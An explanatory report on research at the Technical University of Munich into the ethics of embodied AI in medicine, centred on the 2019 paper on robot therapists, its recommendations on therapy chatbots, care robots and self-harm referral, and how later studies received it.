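# Research in Munich on the ethics of embodied AI in medicine: robot therapists and care robots

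## The researchers, their institutions and what they mean by embodied AI

A group of researchers in Munich use the term "embodied artificial intelligence" (embodied AI) for AI that treats or supports a patient directly and has some kind of presence in the encounter. The presence may be virtual, such as a face icon or an animated figure on a screen (an avatar), or physical, such as a robot. The term covers chatbots that help people with depression, a furry robotic seal called Paro for patients with dementia, and the robots with which autistic children practise taking turns.

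Programs and robots of this kind have begun to do things that only trained professionals used to do. Those professionals have obligations. A psychotherapist, for example, has to keep confidences and has to act when a patient talks of suicide. It is not obvious how a chatbot could have such obligations, or who should be held responsible if it responds badly to a suicidal patient. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have studied these questions since 2019, beginning with a paper on robot therapists that surveyed the field and its ethical problems. From 2020, some of them worked on a project in which ethicists, lawyers and social scientists joined the team building GARMI, a humanoid service robot for the care of older people.

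### The authors of the 2019 paper

In *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now*, Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx (2019) assessed the ethical and social implications of using embodied AI in psychiatry, psychology and psychotherapy. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published the paper on 9 May 2019. Six days later, in *Robot therapists need rules* (2019), the Technical University of Munich presented it to the press as the first systematic survey of embodied AI applications for mental health.

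Amelia Fiske is a cultural anthropologist with a doctorate from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. She did long field research in Ecuador before she came to Munich, and has worked with bioethicists since 2017. The Technical University of Munich now lists her as a Senior Research Associate at its Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, where she also worked in 2019. Her current project, *PARTIALJUSTICE*, is also about the social effects of AI, but outside the clinic. According to the university, it runs from September 2025 to August 2030 and examines how marginalised groups experience harm from AI and what they would want done about it.

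Alena Buyx trained as a physician and also has degrees in philosophy and sociology. She held posts in Kiel, in Münster, at Harvard and in London before moving to Munich. In London, according to the Technical University of Munich, she was assistant director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. She sat on the German Ethics Council from 2016 to 2024 and chaired it for the last four of those years. She is now Professor of Ethics in Medicine and Health Technologies and directs the institute where Fiske works. She has also been a member of the German government's Expert Council on Health and Resilience since 2024, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. med. Alena Buyx M.A. phil., FRSA*.

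The clinician among the three was Peter Henningsen, a neurologist who moved into psychosomatic medicine, the specialty that treats bodily complaints together with their psychological side. His research deals with pain and exhaustion for which doctors find no adequate organic cause. *Peter Henningsen* (2005), the Technical University of Munich's announcement of his appointment to its chair of psychosomatic medicine, mentions training in group psychotherapy and clinical hypnosis, so he brought a therapist's training to the paper. He was also dean of the medical school from 2010 to 2019, according to the university's *Prof. Dr. Peter Henningsen*. He therefore held that office when he argued, in the press release of May 2019, that young doctors should meet the topic while still at medical school, which gives the remark some weight. An undated entry in the German hospital directory, Deutsches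 Krankenhaus Verzeichnis' *Klinik und Poliklinik für Psychosomatische Medizin und Psychotherapie*, lists him as director of the psychosomatic clinic.

The journal's page for the paper by Fiske and colleagues lists Fiske and Buyx at the Institute for History and Ethics of Medicine, part of the School of Medicine at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). It lists Henningsen at the Department of Psychosomatic Medicine and Psychotherapy at the Klinikum rechts der Isar, the university's hospital. TUM founded the ethics institute in 1972 as an institute for the history of medicine and medical sociology. According to the university's page *About the institute*, it now focuses on medical ethics, research ethics and the ethics of new health technologies.

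The 2019 paper came from a medical school. Neither affiliation is the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS), the TUM center that later became a partner in this research. The press release named the Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MSRM), rather than MCTS, as the wider setting. At MSRM, Buyx worked with computer scientists, engineers and social scientists.

### The Munich Center for Technology in Society

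The MCTS was a center for science and technology studies (STS), the social-science field that examines how technology and society shape each other. It grew out of a national funding contest. In June 2012 the German Council of Science and Humanities and the German Research Foundation named the Technical University of Munich (TUM) a "University of Excellence" for the second time, which brought the university at least €165 million for the years to 2017. In *TUM retains its title of University of Excellence* (2012), the university announced the MCTS as one of the new centers it would set up with this funding. Sociologists, ethicists, philosophers, historians, political scientists, economists and media scholars were to work there with engineers and natural scientists, and to talk to the public and policymakers.

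Robots for older people were on the center's agenda from the start, though with a different purpose from GARMI's. In *Where technology meets society* (2013), the Technical University of Munich described the first five MCTS projects. In one of them, engineers, medical scientists and philosophers planned to put robotics into housing for older people and find out whether it could help pensioners keep working at home or nearby. They also intended to study how older people would react to such an offer, socially and psychologically, which later research on care robots examines too.

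The MCTS joined the work on medical AI through Ruth Müller, who had studied molecular biology and then sociology in Vienna and came to the center in February 2015 as Assistant Professor of Science and Technology Policy. In an August 2020 interview published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*, Buyx announced a pilot project with two other TUM centers, the robotics school MSRM under its director Sami Haddadin and the MCTS with Müller. The project was meant to try embedded ethics, in which ethicists belong to a development team from the first day, attend its regular meetings and raise problems while the engineers can still change the design.

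A month earlier, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published the proposal behind the pilot. Fiske, Buyx, Müller and Haddadin were among its eight authors, but Henningsen was not. Fiske and Buyx therefore took part in both the paper on robot therapists and the work with roboticists, while their partners changed from a psychosomatic clinic to a robotics school and an STS center. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) funded the pilot. The Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Ruth Müller* lists the bidt project as Responsible Robotics, running from April 2020 to June 2023.

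In 2021 TUM was replacing its faculties with larger schools. On 14 October it opened a School of Social Sciences and Technology, which merged the MCTS with the faculties for governance and for educational sciences, as the Technical University of Munich reported in *TUM launches School of Social Sciences and Technology* (2021). The MCTS became the new school's Department of Science, Technology and Society (STS). More than 70 researchers moved to the department, and the university planned further professorships in the field, according to the Technical University of Munich's *About the STS Department*. The sociologists in the Responsible Robotics project therefore began their work at the MCTS and finished it in the STS Department. The Technical University of Munich's *The STS Department* lists Jörg Niewöhner as the current head and Sebastian Pfotenhauer as his deputy. Müller is an associate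 professor there and vice dean for talent management and diversity.

TUM's ethics institute and STS Department now jointly run the Munich Embedded Ethics and Social Science Hub, a standing research group that works on health technologies while their developers are still building them.

### What counts as embodied

In their introduction, Fiske and colleagues describe virtual and robotic therapists as including an algorithm that "responds independently of any expert human guidance" to the patient. The patient receives the response through a virtual presence, such as a face icon, or a physical one, such as a robotic interface. An application must have both the independent algorithm and the presence to fit this description.

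Telemedicine fails the first condition because the face the patient sees on the screen belongs to a human psychiatrist, who decides what to say. Internet self-help programs are also excluded, because the patient works through manuals and questionnaires by herself. Diagnostic software fails the other condition. A program that analyses scans may contain very capable AI, but it has no face or body and does not interact with the patient. Fiske and colleagues left such tools out, partly to keep a broad and growing field manageable.

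The remaining technologies are still very mixed. They include Kaspar and Nao, two robots for work with autistic children; the robotic seal Paro; "avatar coaches" that guide patients through a virtual-reality treatment for fear of heights; and sex robots that some people claim have therapeutic uses. They also include therapy chatbots, which hold therapeutic conversations without a human therapist writing the replies. The paper's examples are Tess, Sara, Wysa and Woebot, which people use through text messages, WhatsApp or internet platforms.

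In robotics, "embodied" usually refers to a machine with a physical body that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so few roboticists would call Woebot embodied. Fiske and colleagues include chatbots such as Woebot because they have "interactive screen presences". This is a generous reading, since someone exchanging text messages with a program sees only words on a screen and perhaps a small picture beside them.

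The press office of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) used a broader definition than the paper. It told journalists that the applications count as embodied because people interact with an artificial agent, which leads to entirely new dynamics. This definition doesn't require presence, so any program that holds a conversation would qualify. A program that a patient only hears over the telephone, for example, would be embodied under the press release's definition but doubtful under the paper's, which leaves the edge of the category open by introducing each example with "such as". The paper's wording is more exact and better to use.

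The wide category makes some sense for an ethical analysis. A patient can grow attached to a chatbot or a robot, confide in it, and misjudge what it understands, and in both cases there may be no clinician present to notice a problem. An engineer concerned with safety would want to separate the two, since only a robot can knock a frail person over. Fiske and colleagues discuss the risks of embodied AI in general, including some that can arise from conversation alone and do not require a physical robot.

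The phrase about independence from human guidance concerns how each response is produced, and leaves open how much a clinician is involved in the treatment as a whole. A therapist could recommend a chatbot for the days between appointments and discuss the conversations with the patient the following week. The chatbot would still be embodied AI, although the treatment would be blended care, which combines sessions with a human professional and digital tools. If the definition excluded such uses, it would contradict the authors' advice that mental health professionals should ideally supervise embodied AI.

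The definition also doesn't depend on how difficult the task is. Fiske and colleagues distinguish simpler support, such as comfort and company, from high-level interventions that only psychotherapists used to provide, and they note that AI agents now attempt both. Paro offers the simpler support, while Woebot is at least an attempt at high-level intervention. A care robot such as GARMI fits the definition too, to the extent that it responds to patients by itself, although the 2019 paper was about mental health and GARMI's developers intend it for the daily care of older people.

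### Four principles from medical ethics

Fiske and colleagues judged these applications by four established principles of medical ethics, citing Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Each principle clearly applies to therapy.

Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good. A woman in a remote district with no therapist nearby might learn from a chatbot how to recognise and interrupt anxious thoughts. If that helps her, beneficence is a reason to offer her the chatbot.

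Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm the patient. Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he wants to die, and it replies with a breathing exercise. Whoever offered him the chatbot as treatment has exposed him to a harm that a competent therapist would have tried to prevent.

Respect for autonomy means that patients decide about their own treatment, which they can do only if they understand it. Fiske and colleagues give the example of a patient who wrongly assumes that a doctor reads the messages she sends to a chatbot. Even if she agreed to the treatment, she did not understand what she was agreeing to.

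Justice concerns the fair distribution of care. A health service would act unjustly if it closed its counselling centres in poor districts and gave the residents an app while patients elsewhere kept their therapists, even if the app worked reasonably well.

The principles have no fixed ranking, and they can conflict in a single case. One such case is set in the remote district. A therapy bot detects from a patient's speech that her risk of self-harm has risen, but the district has no service to refer her to. Beneficence was the reason for offering the bot where services were lacking, but that lack now makes the bot dangerous. Fiske and colleagues, who raise the case, do not resolve it. They regard some provision as arguably better than none, and ask what should happen next.

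Other worries in the paper don't fit any of the four principles very well. One is that people who spend much time with artificial agents may turn away from the people around them. Another is that such agents may change how patients understand themselves. Here Fiske and colleagues draw on STS, citing *Laboratory Life*, a classic of the field by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, to support the idea that the objects people use also alter and limit what people do. Fiske works partly in STS, so the Munich research on medical AI was already drawing on the field a year before the MCTS became involved.

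## The 2019 paper on robot therapists: its analysis and recommendations

*Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* briefly describes the existing systems, discusses their benefits and dangers, and ends with seven recommendations. Few of the systems had reached everyday clinical use by 2019. Fiske and colleagues wrote that for most of them, large and rigorous studies either did not exist or were still at the pilot stage. The findings in the next few paragraphs therefore reflect the limited evidence available at the time.

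### The systems and the early evidence

Fiske and colleagues could cite a randomised trial of the chatbot Woebot. The trial, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. For two weeks, 34 of them chatted with Woebot, which taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which patients learn to notice and correct distorted thoughts. The other 36 received a link to an ebook about depression in college students. Afterwards, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression questionnaire and the ebook group 13.7, a moderate effect (d = 0.44). Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

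The trial had several weaknesses. In the ebook group, 31% dropped out, against 9% of the Woebot group, and nobody checked whether the gains lasted. The ebook contained no CBT, so the result may be due to the exercises rather than the conversation. Fitzpatrick and colleagues were affiliated with Stanford and Woebot Labs, the company behind the bot. The 2019 paper is about embodied AI, but its main evidence on chatbots came from this trial, in which the researchers called Woebot "nonembodied" because they used "embodied" only for agents with a graphical face.

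For Tess, another chatbot, the paper cites a one-page piece in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. It does not cite *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018), a full trial report published eight days before Fiske and colleagues submitted their manuscript. In that trial, 74 students at American universities either used Tess for two or four weeks or received the same ebook as in the Woebot trial. Compared with the ebook group, anxiety fell in both Tess groups, but depression fell significantly only in the two-week group. A later pilot trial, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students*, found no significant difference on either measure.

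In August 2026, Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, deleted a sentence from the Tess report quoting Tess's reply to a lonely user. The Woebot paper contains the same reply, word for word, but attributes it to Woebot. The team could not check what Tess had written because its maker had gone out of business and the chat transcripts no longer existed.

Fiske and colleagues next discussed avatars for people with psychosis who hear voices. They described these as computer-generated faces that "interact with a patient via intelligent algorithms", and their leading example was the AVATAR project in London. In that project, however, a therapist speaks for the avatar, as Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018) explain in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*. The patient first designs a face for the being behind the voice, then talks to it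 on a monitor. The therapist sits in a second room with a control panel and speaks either as the therapist or as the avatar, whose voice is altered to resemble the one the patient hears. In the early sessions the avatar repeats the voice's usual insults while the therapist encourages the patient to answer back. Later the therapist makes the avatar back down and acknowledge the patient's strengths.

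A clinician speaks every word in AVATAR therapy, which puts it outside the paper's own definition of embodied AI. For the applications they exclude, Fiske and colleagues even cite studies of robots that a human operates remotely. Craig (2025), in *AVATAR therapy*, still describes the therapy as "supported by a therapist".

This mistake matters because the AVATAR trial was larger and longer than either chatbot trial. Craig and colleagues assigned 150 patients to the avatar or to supportive counselling. After 12 weeks, hallucinations had eased by 3.8 points more in the avatar group on a 44-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.7). This result supports the therapy but isn't evidence about AI. Without this trial, the survey has a pilot trial, a case report and a content analysis of a similar virtual-reality treatment for hearing voices.

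The evidence for the robots was weaker still. Fiske and colleagues call the outcomes for the robotic seal Paro "promising", citing a 2012 systematic review and an article in *The Guardian*. For its effects on mood and loneliness, they cite a 2007 study in a care house and a trial protocol, which contains no results. Autistic children use the robots Kaspar and Nao to practise skills such as imitation, taking turns and responding to another's gaze. A 2016 review found that autistic people often performed better with a robot than with a human therapist and spoke more spontaneously. It measured behaviour during sessions with a robot, although the therapy is meant to help with behaviour around other people.

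Sex robots are the most controversial example in the paper. Companies were already selling models such as Roxxxy, which speaks, senses touch and learns its owner's preferences. Proponents suggested them for people with erectile dysfunction or anxiety about sex, and for disabled or elderly people without partners. Some researchers had asked whether the robots could treat paedophilia or reduce rape. Fiske and colleagues cite no clinical trial for any of these uses.

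### The benefits

Fiske and colleagues thought the greatest benefit was access. A chatbot can reach people in remote districts, people whose insurance doesn't cover therapy, and people who would be ashamed to be seen at a clinic. It requires no screening or admission, is available at any hour, and doesn't lose patience. If it handled mild depression, professionals would have more time for severe cases.

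They also argued that some patients do better because no human is present. In one study of hospital discharge, patients strongly preferred a virtual nurse to a human one because they could set the pace of the explanation, which helps people who read poorly. A patient may also find it easier to admit to a machine that she has stopped taking her tablets.

The early trials support only part of this. Their participants were mostly students at American universities. Fitzpatrick and colleagues noted that campuses commonly offer free or cheap counselling, and saw stigma as the main thing that kept students away. A good result with students therefore gives some support to the argument about shame, but very little to the argument about remote districts, where users may be older, more seriously ill and without other help. No trial in the survey compared using a chatbot with having no services in such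 a place.

### The concerns

The first danger the paper lists is malfunction. People who worked with healthcare robots had told interviewers about a woman stuck in a lift with a robot and another whom a robot ran over. A chatbot can also fail by ceasing to respond in the middle of a conversation. The next danger is that others might steal the intimate information that companion robots and therapy apps gather, or use it for surveillance. A device with a camera also films visitors who never agreed to be filmed.

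Fiske and colleagues found no guidance specific to AI in mental health services, and no advice on preparing young doctors for patients who already use it. Health systems normally evaluate a new product's benefits, risks and costs in a formal health technology assessment before they adopt it. A free chatbot bypasses this assessment because patients can download it themselves. The researchers feared that regulators would close these gaps only after someone had been hurt.

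Fiske and colleagues also worried that health services would use AI as an excuse to cut human care. Chatbot makers usually insist that they don't mean to replace therapists, but the people who set health budgets could still use chatbots that way. Fiske and colleagues saw more promise in blended care. They thought AI could be "decidedly better than no services at all" where services are scarce, but no substitute for the many-layered care of a rich health system.

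Fiske and colleagues called it "entirely unclear" how an AI system could take on a therapist's duty to alert others when a patient threatens to harm herself or someone else. They left open whether a clinician's supervision should always be compulsory. A therapist who hears talk of self-harm also weighs what she knows about the patient's life, which is a reason to require supervision. But many apps operate outside any clinic, and the programs were getting better at spotting illness.

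Consent raises other difficulties. An old man may not understand what the robot in his living room is or that it monitors him. Patients with dementia, children and people in an acute phase of schizophrenia may be unable to consent, and the paper proposes no procedure for them. Even a competent adult can be confused about who is listening. Woebot's users learned on the first day that the program was closer to a self-help book than to a person, and that a psychologist was monitoring its use, though not in real time. A user could easily forget the delay and believe the psychologist was following the conversation live.

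Manipulation is also a risk. Fiske and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with requests from a robot than with requests from a person. This could help a patient change a stubborn habit, but it could also push a lonely patient who has nobody to talk to about it into something she hasn't thought through. Fiske and colleagues don't settle where helpful persuasion becomes manipulation.

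In psychotherapy, transference means that a patient directs at the therapist feelings that come from other relationships. A trained therapist can notice this and use it in the treatment. Fiske and colleagues pointed out that a robot therapist is not a person, and they doubted that machines could handle transference. They added that patients who are ill or living in institutions may be especially susceptible to such attachments. The Woebot trial gives some support to this concern. After only two weeks, users called the program "he" and "a friend", and one hoped they could be friends forever. They meant this as praise, and feeling accompanied may be part of why such a program helps, so it is hard to see how a designer could keep the benefit and remove the risk.

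Algorithms can reproduce sexist or racist bias from the data and choices used to build them. Fiske and colleagues wanted the algorithms to be open to scrutiny and someone to explain them to patients and families, but they didn't know how to explain them to patients with impaired mental capacity.

The long-term concerns are the most speculative. Patients might become dependent on a comforting robot. An autistic child might learn to take turns with Kaspar but still not do so with a classmate, so the paper recommends that researchers also measure behaviour with humans. Whether behaviour carries over to people is a more alarming question with sex robots. If a robot offered as treatment for paedophilia does not reduce a patient's interest in children, it may have let him practise abuse. Some manufacturers sold childlike models or robots with a personality that resists advances, and critics feared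 that these would make sexual violence seem normal. Fiske and colleagues also thought such devices encourage a narrow view of illness, because a machine that treats one symptom does not address the patient's relationships and circumstances.

### The seven recommendations

The paper closes with seven recommendations, which Fiske and colleagues call preliminary. In plain words:

1. There should be clear guidance on whether embodied AI, and which kinds of it, must pass health technology assessment and obtain regulatory approval. It should also cover services that no health professional supervises.
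2. Professional associations in mental health should write guidelines on the best use of AI, including blended care, and on training young doctors for it.
3. Health services should treat AI as an addition to existing care and never as an excuse to reduce it. Someone should monitor its effect on the services that patients can get.
4. Trained professionals should ideally supervise embodied AI. Apps and bots outside mental health care should have to demonstrate reliable ways of assessing risk and referring users to appropriate services.
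5. Providers should use embodied AI openly. They need guidance on when and how to obtain consent, and on vulnerability, manipulation, coercion and privacy.
6. Experts should examine the algorithms for bias and other faults, and the public should be able to debate and shape them. Health professionals should ideally learn to explain to patients what the algorithms do.
7. Researchers should study how embodied AI affects the therapeutic relationship, other human relationships and patients' sense of themselves, and should keep watching for long-term effects such as objectification.

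Only the second recommendation clearly identifies who should act. The first and fifth are calls for guidance but provide none, which is reasonable for a survey of a young field but leaves a regulator with little to apply. The fourth is stricter because it sets a condition that a product could fail to meet.

### A risk of self-harm with nowhere to refer the patient

That condition is problematic in a case that Fiske and colleagues raise themselves, in which a bot detects a woman's risk of self-harm in a district with no service to refer her to. A human therapist there would have no such service either, but could stay on the phone with her, call her sister or drive her to a hospital in the next district. The bot can keep talking, urge her to contact someone, or alert a person she named beforehand.

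Woebot already gave users who mentioned suicide or self-harm the numbers of a helpline and a crisis text line, and encouraged them to call 911 in an emergency. (It later included referral prompts too, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, but is no longer available.) Tess gave out similar numbers and encouraged users to end the chat and seek professional help. Tess could also connect users with a counsellor, but Fulmer and colleagues left that function out of their trial to match the Woebot study. Someone answers these numbers in the United States, but in a district with no crisis line, the woman might be given a number that nobody answers, and she would lose her only contact by ending the chat.

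Fiske and colleagues don't define "reliable" or "appropriate services", so it is unclear whether a helpline number would count as a reliable pathway. If referral has to lead to care that the patient can reach, no developer could meet the condition in the woman's district, and the rule would bar the bot from the places where they expect it to bring the greatest benefit. If a telephone number is enough, almost any app would pass and the rule would protect few people.

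A good argument for a strict rule is that calling a bot better than nothing assumes it does no harm, but a woman who trusts a bot may put off a long journey to a hospital that she would otherwise have made. However, most users will never be in such danger, and a ban would take the bot away from them too. Nor would a ban make the woman safer if she would not have sought help anyway. Fiske and colleagues seem to have been undecided, since they write "decidedly better" in their passage on scarce services but "arguably better than nothing" when they discuss this case.

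One solution would be to allow the bot if its provider pays for a clinician whom the bot can contact by telephone or video. Few users would need the clinician at once, so one clinician could cover many users. This would still make the service more expensive and require trained staff, whose scarcity was the reason for using a bot. The paper doesn't consider this option.

A year later, Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx (2020) repeated the paper's main argument in a chapter, *The Implications of Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare for Digital Wellbeing*, and again called for randomised trials of benefits and harms. The volume's editors, Burr and Floridi (2020), add a useful question in *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* by asking when an automated decision gives anyone the right to intervene. In a clinic, doctor and patient normally decide together, and the patient's consent helps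 to make the treatment legitimate. Schools that search social media for vulnerable students have no comparable procedure.

This complicates the self-harm case even where a hospital exists. The bot might alert the hospital because of a pattern in the woman's speech, and an ambulance crew might arrive at her door when she was never in danger. A referral system therefore also needs a way to handle false alarms, and it must be clear what the woman agreed to when she started the chat.

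### The method and the press release

Fiske and colleagues describe their method in one short paragraph. They conducted a "thematic literature search" and analysed the results using established principles of medical ethics, looking at benefits, then general concerns, then specific ones. They name no databases, search terms or dates, and don't report how many works they found or rejected. Craig and colleagues mainly report a clinical trial, but for their background reading they list three databases, the search terms and the period from 1950 to June 2017.

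This matters little for the ethical arguments, since the self-harm case is just as difficult wherever Fiske and colleagues found it. It matters more for their statements about evidence, because a reader can't tell whether the "promising" studies are typical or just the ones they came across. Several of their sources are newspaper and magazine articles, and they might have caught the mistake about AVATAR therapy if they had followed a documented procedure for checking the original trials.

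The Technical University of Munich's press release describes the 2019 paper as the "first systematic survey". "Systematic" is too strong, since nobody could repeat the search, and "first" needs a qualification. *Embodied Conversational Agents in Clinical Psychology* (Provoost, Lau and colleagues, 2017) had already reviewed the technology and evidence for computer-generated characters in the same journal, and Fiske and colleagues cite it. The 2019 paper was broader, since it included robots and focused on the ethics. It may well have been the first to do that across the whole field.

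The release also went further than the paper on regulation. In it, Buyx stated that therapeutic AI applications "are medical products" and need appropriate approval processes, while the paper leaves open whether some of them should be subject to approval, and which. Buyx also told journalists that programs able to recognise suicidal thoughts must follow clear warning protocols, as therapists do. This is sensible, but the paper had identified no agreed way to put it into practice.

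Buyx also described the algorithms as trained on enormous data sets and able to produce "genuine therapeutic statements". This description doesn't fit Woebot and Tess, the two chatbots with trial results, well. Woebot followed a decision tree with some language processing at certain points, and Tess replied with statements that mental health professionals had reviewed in advance.

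## How the 2019 paper was received, and what later evidence and law say

In June 2026, TUM's publication portal showed 594 citations of the paper by Fiske and colleagues, based on Scopus, a large database of academic literature. Such a count includes both works that build on a paper and works that cite it only to support the statement that therapy chatbots exist. The three citing works discussed below use the paper in quite different ways, but none was written to refute it.

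### What later authors took from the paper

Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) make the fullest use of the 2019 paper, in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*. They collected 101 articles on the ethics of using conversational AI (programs that use AI to hold a dialogue) as a therapist. Unlike Fiske and colleagues, they documented their search. They found only 35 of the articles through seven databases and the other 66 through reference lists and exploratory searches.

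Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite two works by Fiske and her co-authors for points that all appear in the 2019 paper, such as the unsettled duty of care and the possible loss of human treatment. But they report Fiske and colleagues as arguing that conversational AI cannot deal with transference, the feelings a patient directs at it, whereas the 2019 paper said only that this "remains to be seen".

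Fiske and colleagues had worried that treatment with a robot might only improve how patients get on with machines. They were writing about autistic children and sex robots, but Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues repeat the worry about chatbots. It is weaker there, because a patient who has learned from a chatbot to question gloomy thoughts can do so alone, while a child needs another person to take turns with.

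Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) cite the Munich paper only once in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, although the title suggests a reply to it. They cite it, alongside two other works, for the concern that people with little access to care may use chatbots as a substitute for therapy without understanding the chatbots' limits. They develop this concern using the concept of "therapeutic misconception" from research ethics, which occurs when someone in a clinical trial believes that the doctors chose the treatment for her benefit, although the purpose of the trial is to gain knowledge. They argue that chatbot users can make a similar mistake by overestimating the treatment they are getting.

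Their example is an invented patient, Jane, who travels two hours to see her therapist and has just lost her job. The therapist suggests seeing her less often and adding a chatbot for $10 a month, which will report on Jane's moods and raise an alarm if they change sharply. Jane improves and confides in the chatbot more than she did in the therapist. A few months later, a new job overwhelms her and she tells the chatbot she is having suicidal thoughts. It offers exercises and helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot could not do more.

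The 2019 discussion of consent includes a patient who thinks a doctor is reading her messages. Jane knows that she is writing to a program, and her therapist has told her what it is for, but she still expects too much of it. Telling patients the truth at the start may therefore not be enough. The alarm did work, though, because Jane had a therapist who could respond to it.

Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Waiting for a digital therapist*, cite the Munich paper only as background. They ask what would have to happen before a program could deliver full psychotherapy, and they see three obstacles. Psychologists still disagree about what makes therapy work, so developers don't know what to build. Therapy may depend on a relationship with another person. And the AI of 2023, in their view, could handle only narrow, well-defined tasks. This last obstacle is now much smaller, since people discuss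 almost anything with general-purpose chatbots, but the other two do not depend on how capable the software is.

Like the Munich researchers, Grodniewicz and Hohol mistakenly list avatars for people who hear voices among the uses of AI. They cite the AVATAR trial, in which a therapist speaks for the avatar. Since they cite the trial directly, they may not have taken the mistake from the Munich researchers. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews from September 2026, also counts avatar therapy as a form of chatbot.

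Some later works on the same questions do not cite the 2019 paper. Vilaza and McCashin (2021), in *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?*, judge chatbots for cognitive behavioural therapy by the same four principles and add a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people can see and understand how a system reaches its results. Jurblum and Selzer (2024), in *Potential promises and perils of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, write as psychiatrists in Australia about a future AI therapist with a lifelike face and voice. Both papers reach conclusions close to those of Fiske and colleagues, which suggests that the problems are fairly easy to see from different starting points.

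The paper's vocabulary has been adopted less than its arguments. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues included "embodied AI" in their search, but most of the articles they found use the terms "chatbot" or "conversational agent". Their survey, the largest of these, also left out robots that serve mainly as companions, such as Paro. *Art psychotherapy meets creative AI* (Zubala, Pease and colleagues, 2025) uses "embodied" for AI that interacts with its physical environment and treats conversational AI as a separate category.

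### Whether a chatbot is a tool or a therapist

Fiske and colleagues asked whether some parts of therapy are beyond any machine, and left the question open. Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel gave a more definite answer in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (2022). In Grodniewicz and Hohol's summary of their argument, a chatbot is not a therapist, because it is not a subject and cannot give reasons or explain the concepts it uses, but it is more than a tool, because patients may experience it as a subject. Sedlakova and Trachsel therefore call chatbots "new artifacts" somewhere between tool and therapist, and think chatbots cannot lead patients to insight about themselves.

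Grodniewicz and Hohol disagree in part. A chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural techniques can help a user see how her emotions, thoughts and behaviour are connected, which they regard as at least an element of self-understanding. In one of their sample conversations, a user enters the thought that nobody loves her, and Woebot asks whether she is assuming that one bad event means things will stay bad. When she agrees, it tells her that this distortion is called overgeneralisation. She can learn from this whether or not the program understands the conversation.

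In another conversation, a user describes feeling empty and seeing the same emptiness in the faces of friends and family. Woebot classifies this as "feeling low". A therapist would probably have asked what the user meant, since the description could be a sign of something other than ordinary sadness. The exercise on overgeneralisation works because the user's problem happens to match one the designers had prepared for.

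The classification also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. Some authors reviewed by Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues fear that calling a chatbot an agent would let its makers avoid responsibility for programming and checking it. Others propose that a human and a system could share accountability. It is hard to see what the system's share would be, since a program can't lose a licence or compensate a patient.

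In a column summarised in DSI's *AI in psychotherapy* (2025), Sedlakova has since suggested that people should instead understand such a program as a fictional character, and that its makers should be open about its simulated nature. Fiske and colleagues had mentioned a related idea, the distinction between deceiving a patient and the "suspension of disbelief" with which people treat a robot as a carer, and said that it needed testing in practice. Comparing a chatbot to a fictional character explains how it can move someone without fooling them. The comparison fits less well when a user mentions suicide, because a character in a novel never has to respond to a reader's emergency.

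Some evidence suggests that reminding users that a chatbot is not a person does not by itself prevent attachment. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon recommend regular reminders, but they also describe a study in which users felt that Woebot was like a real person who showed concern, although it had told them that it was not one. *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person*, a 2021 article on transference to therapy chatbots, opens with a similar case, a student who knows that she is texting a computer but feels heard and understood. The openness that the 2019 paper's fifth recommendation asks for is therefore worth having, but it can't be relied on to prevent attachment.

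### Later evidence on benefits

By 2023, many more trials were available than Fiske and colleagues could consult. Grodniewicz and Hohol report a meta-analysis by Yuhao He and colleagues that combined 32 randomised trials of conversational agents and found improvements in depression, anxiety and general distress, especially in the short term. This is much better evidence than the small student trials of Woebot and Tess, though it does not show how long the gains last.

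Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite a less favourable finding by Skorburg and Yam, who examined four meta-analyses in 2021. They found little or no effect when researchers compared the treatment with an active control, meaning that the other group also received something that might help. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot may be better than waiting for treatment but hardly better than another form of self-help.

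The right comparison depends on the decision. For a woman in a district without therapists, the alternative is no treatment, so modest gains could be worth a good deal to her. A health service that wants to replace counsellors with an app would need to compare the app with counsellors. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues list such comparisons among the research still to be done. Until someone has done it, the third recommendation, that AI should add to existing care and not replace it, remains the safer policy.

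Companies make the evidence for a chatbot look stronger than it is when they call it evidence-based because it uses the principles of a therapy that has good evidence behind it. Grodniewicz and Hohol call this reasoning the "efficacy overflow argument". The evidence for the therapy comes from trained therapists who met their patients over many sessions, so a company still has to test the chatbot itself.

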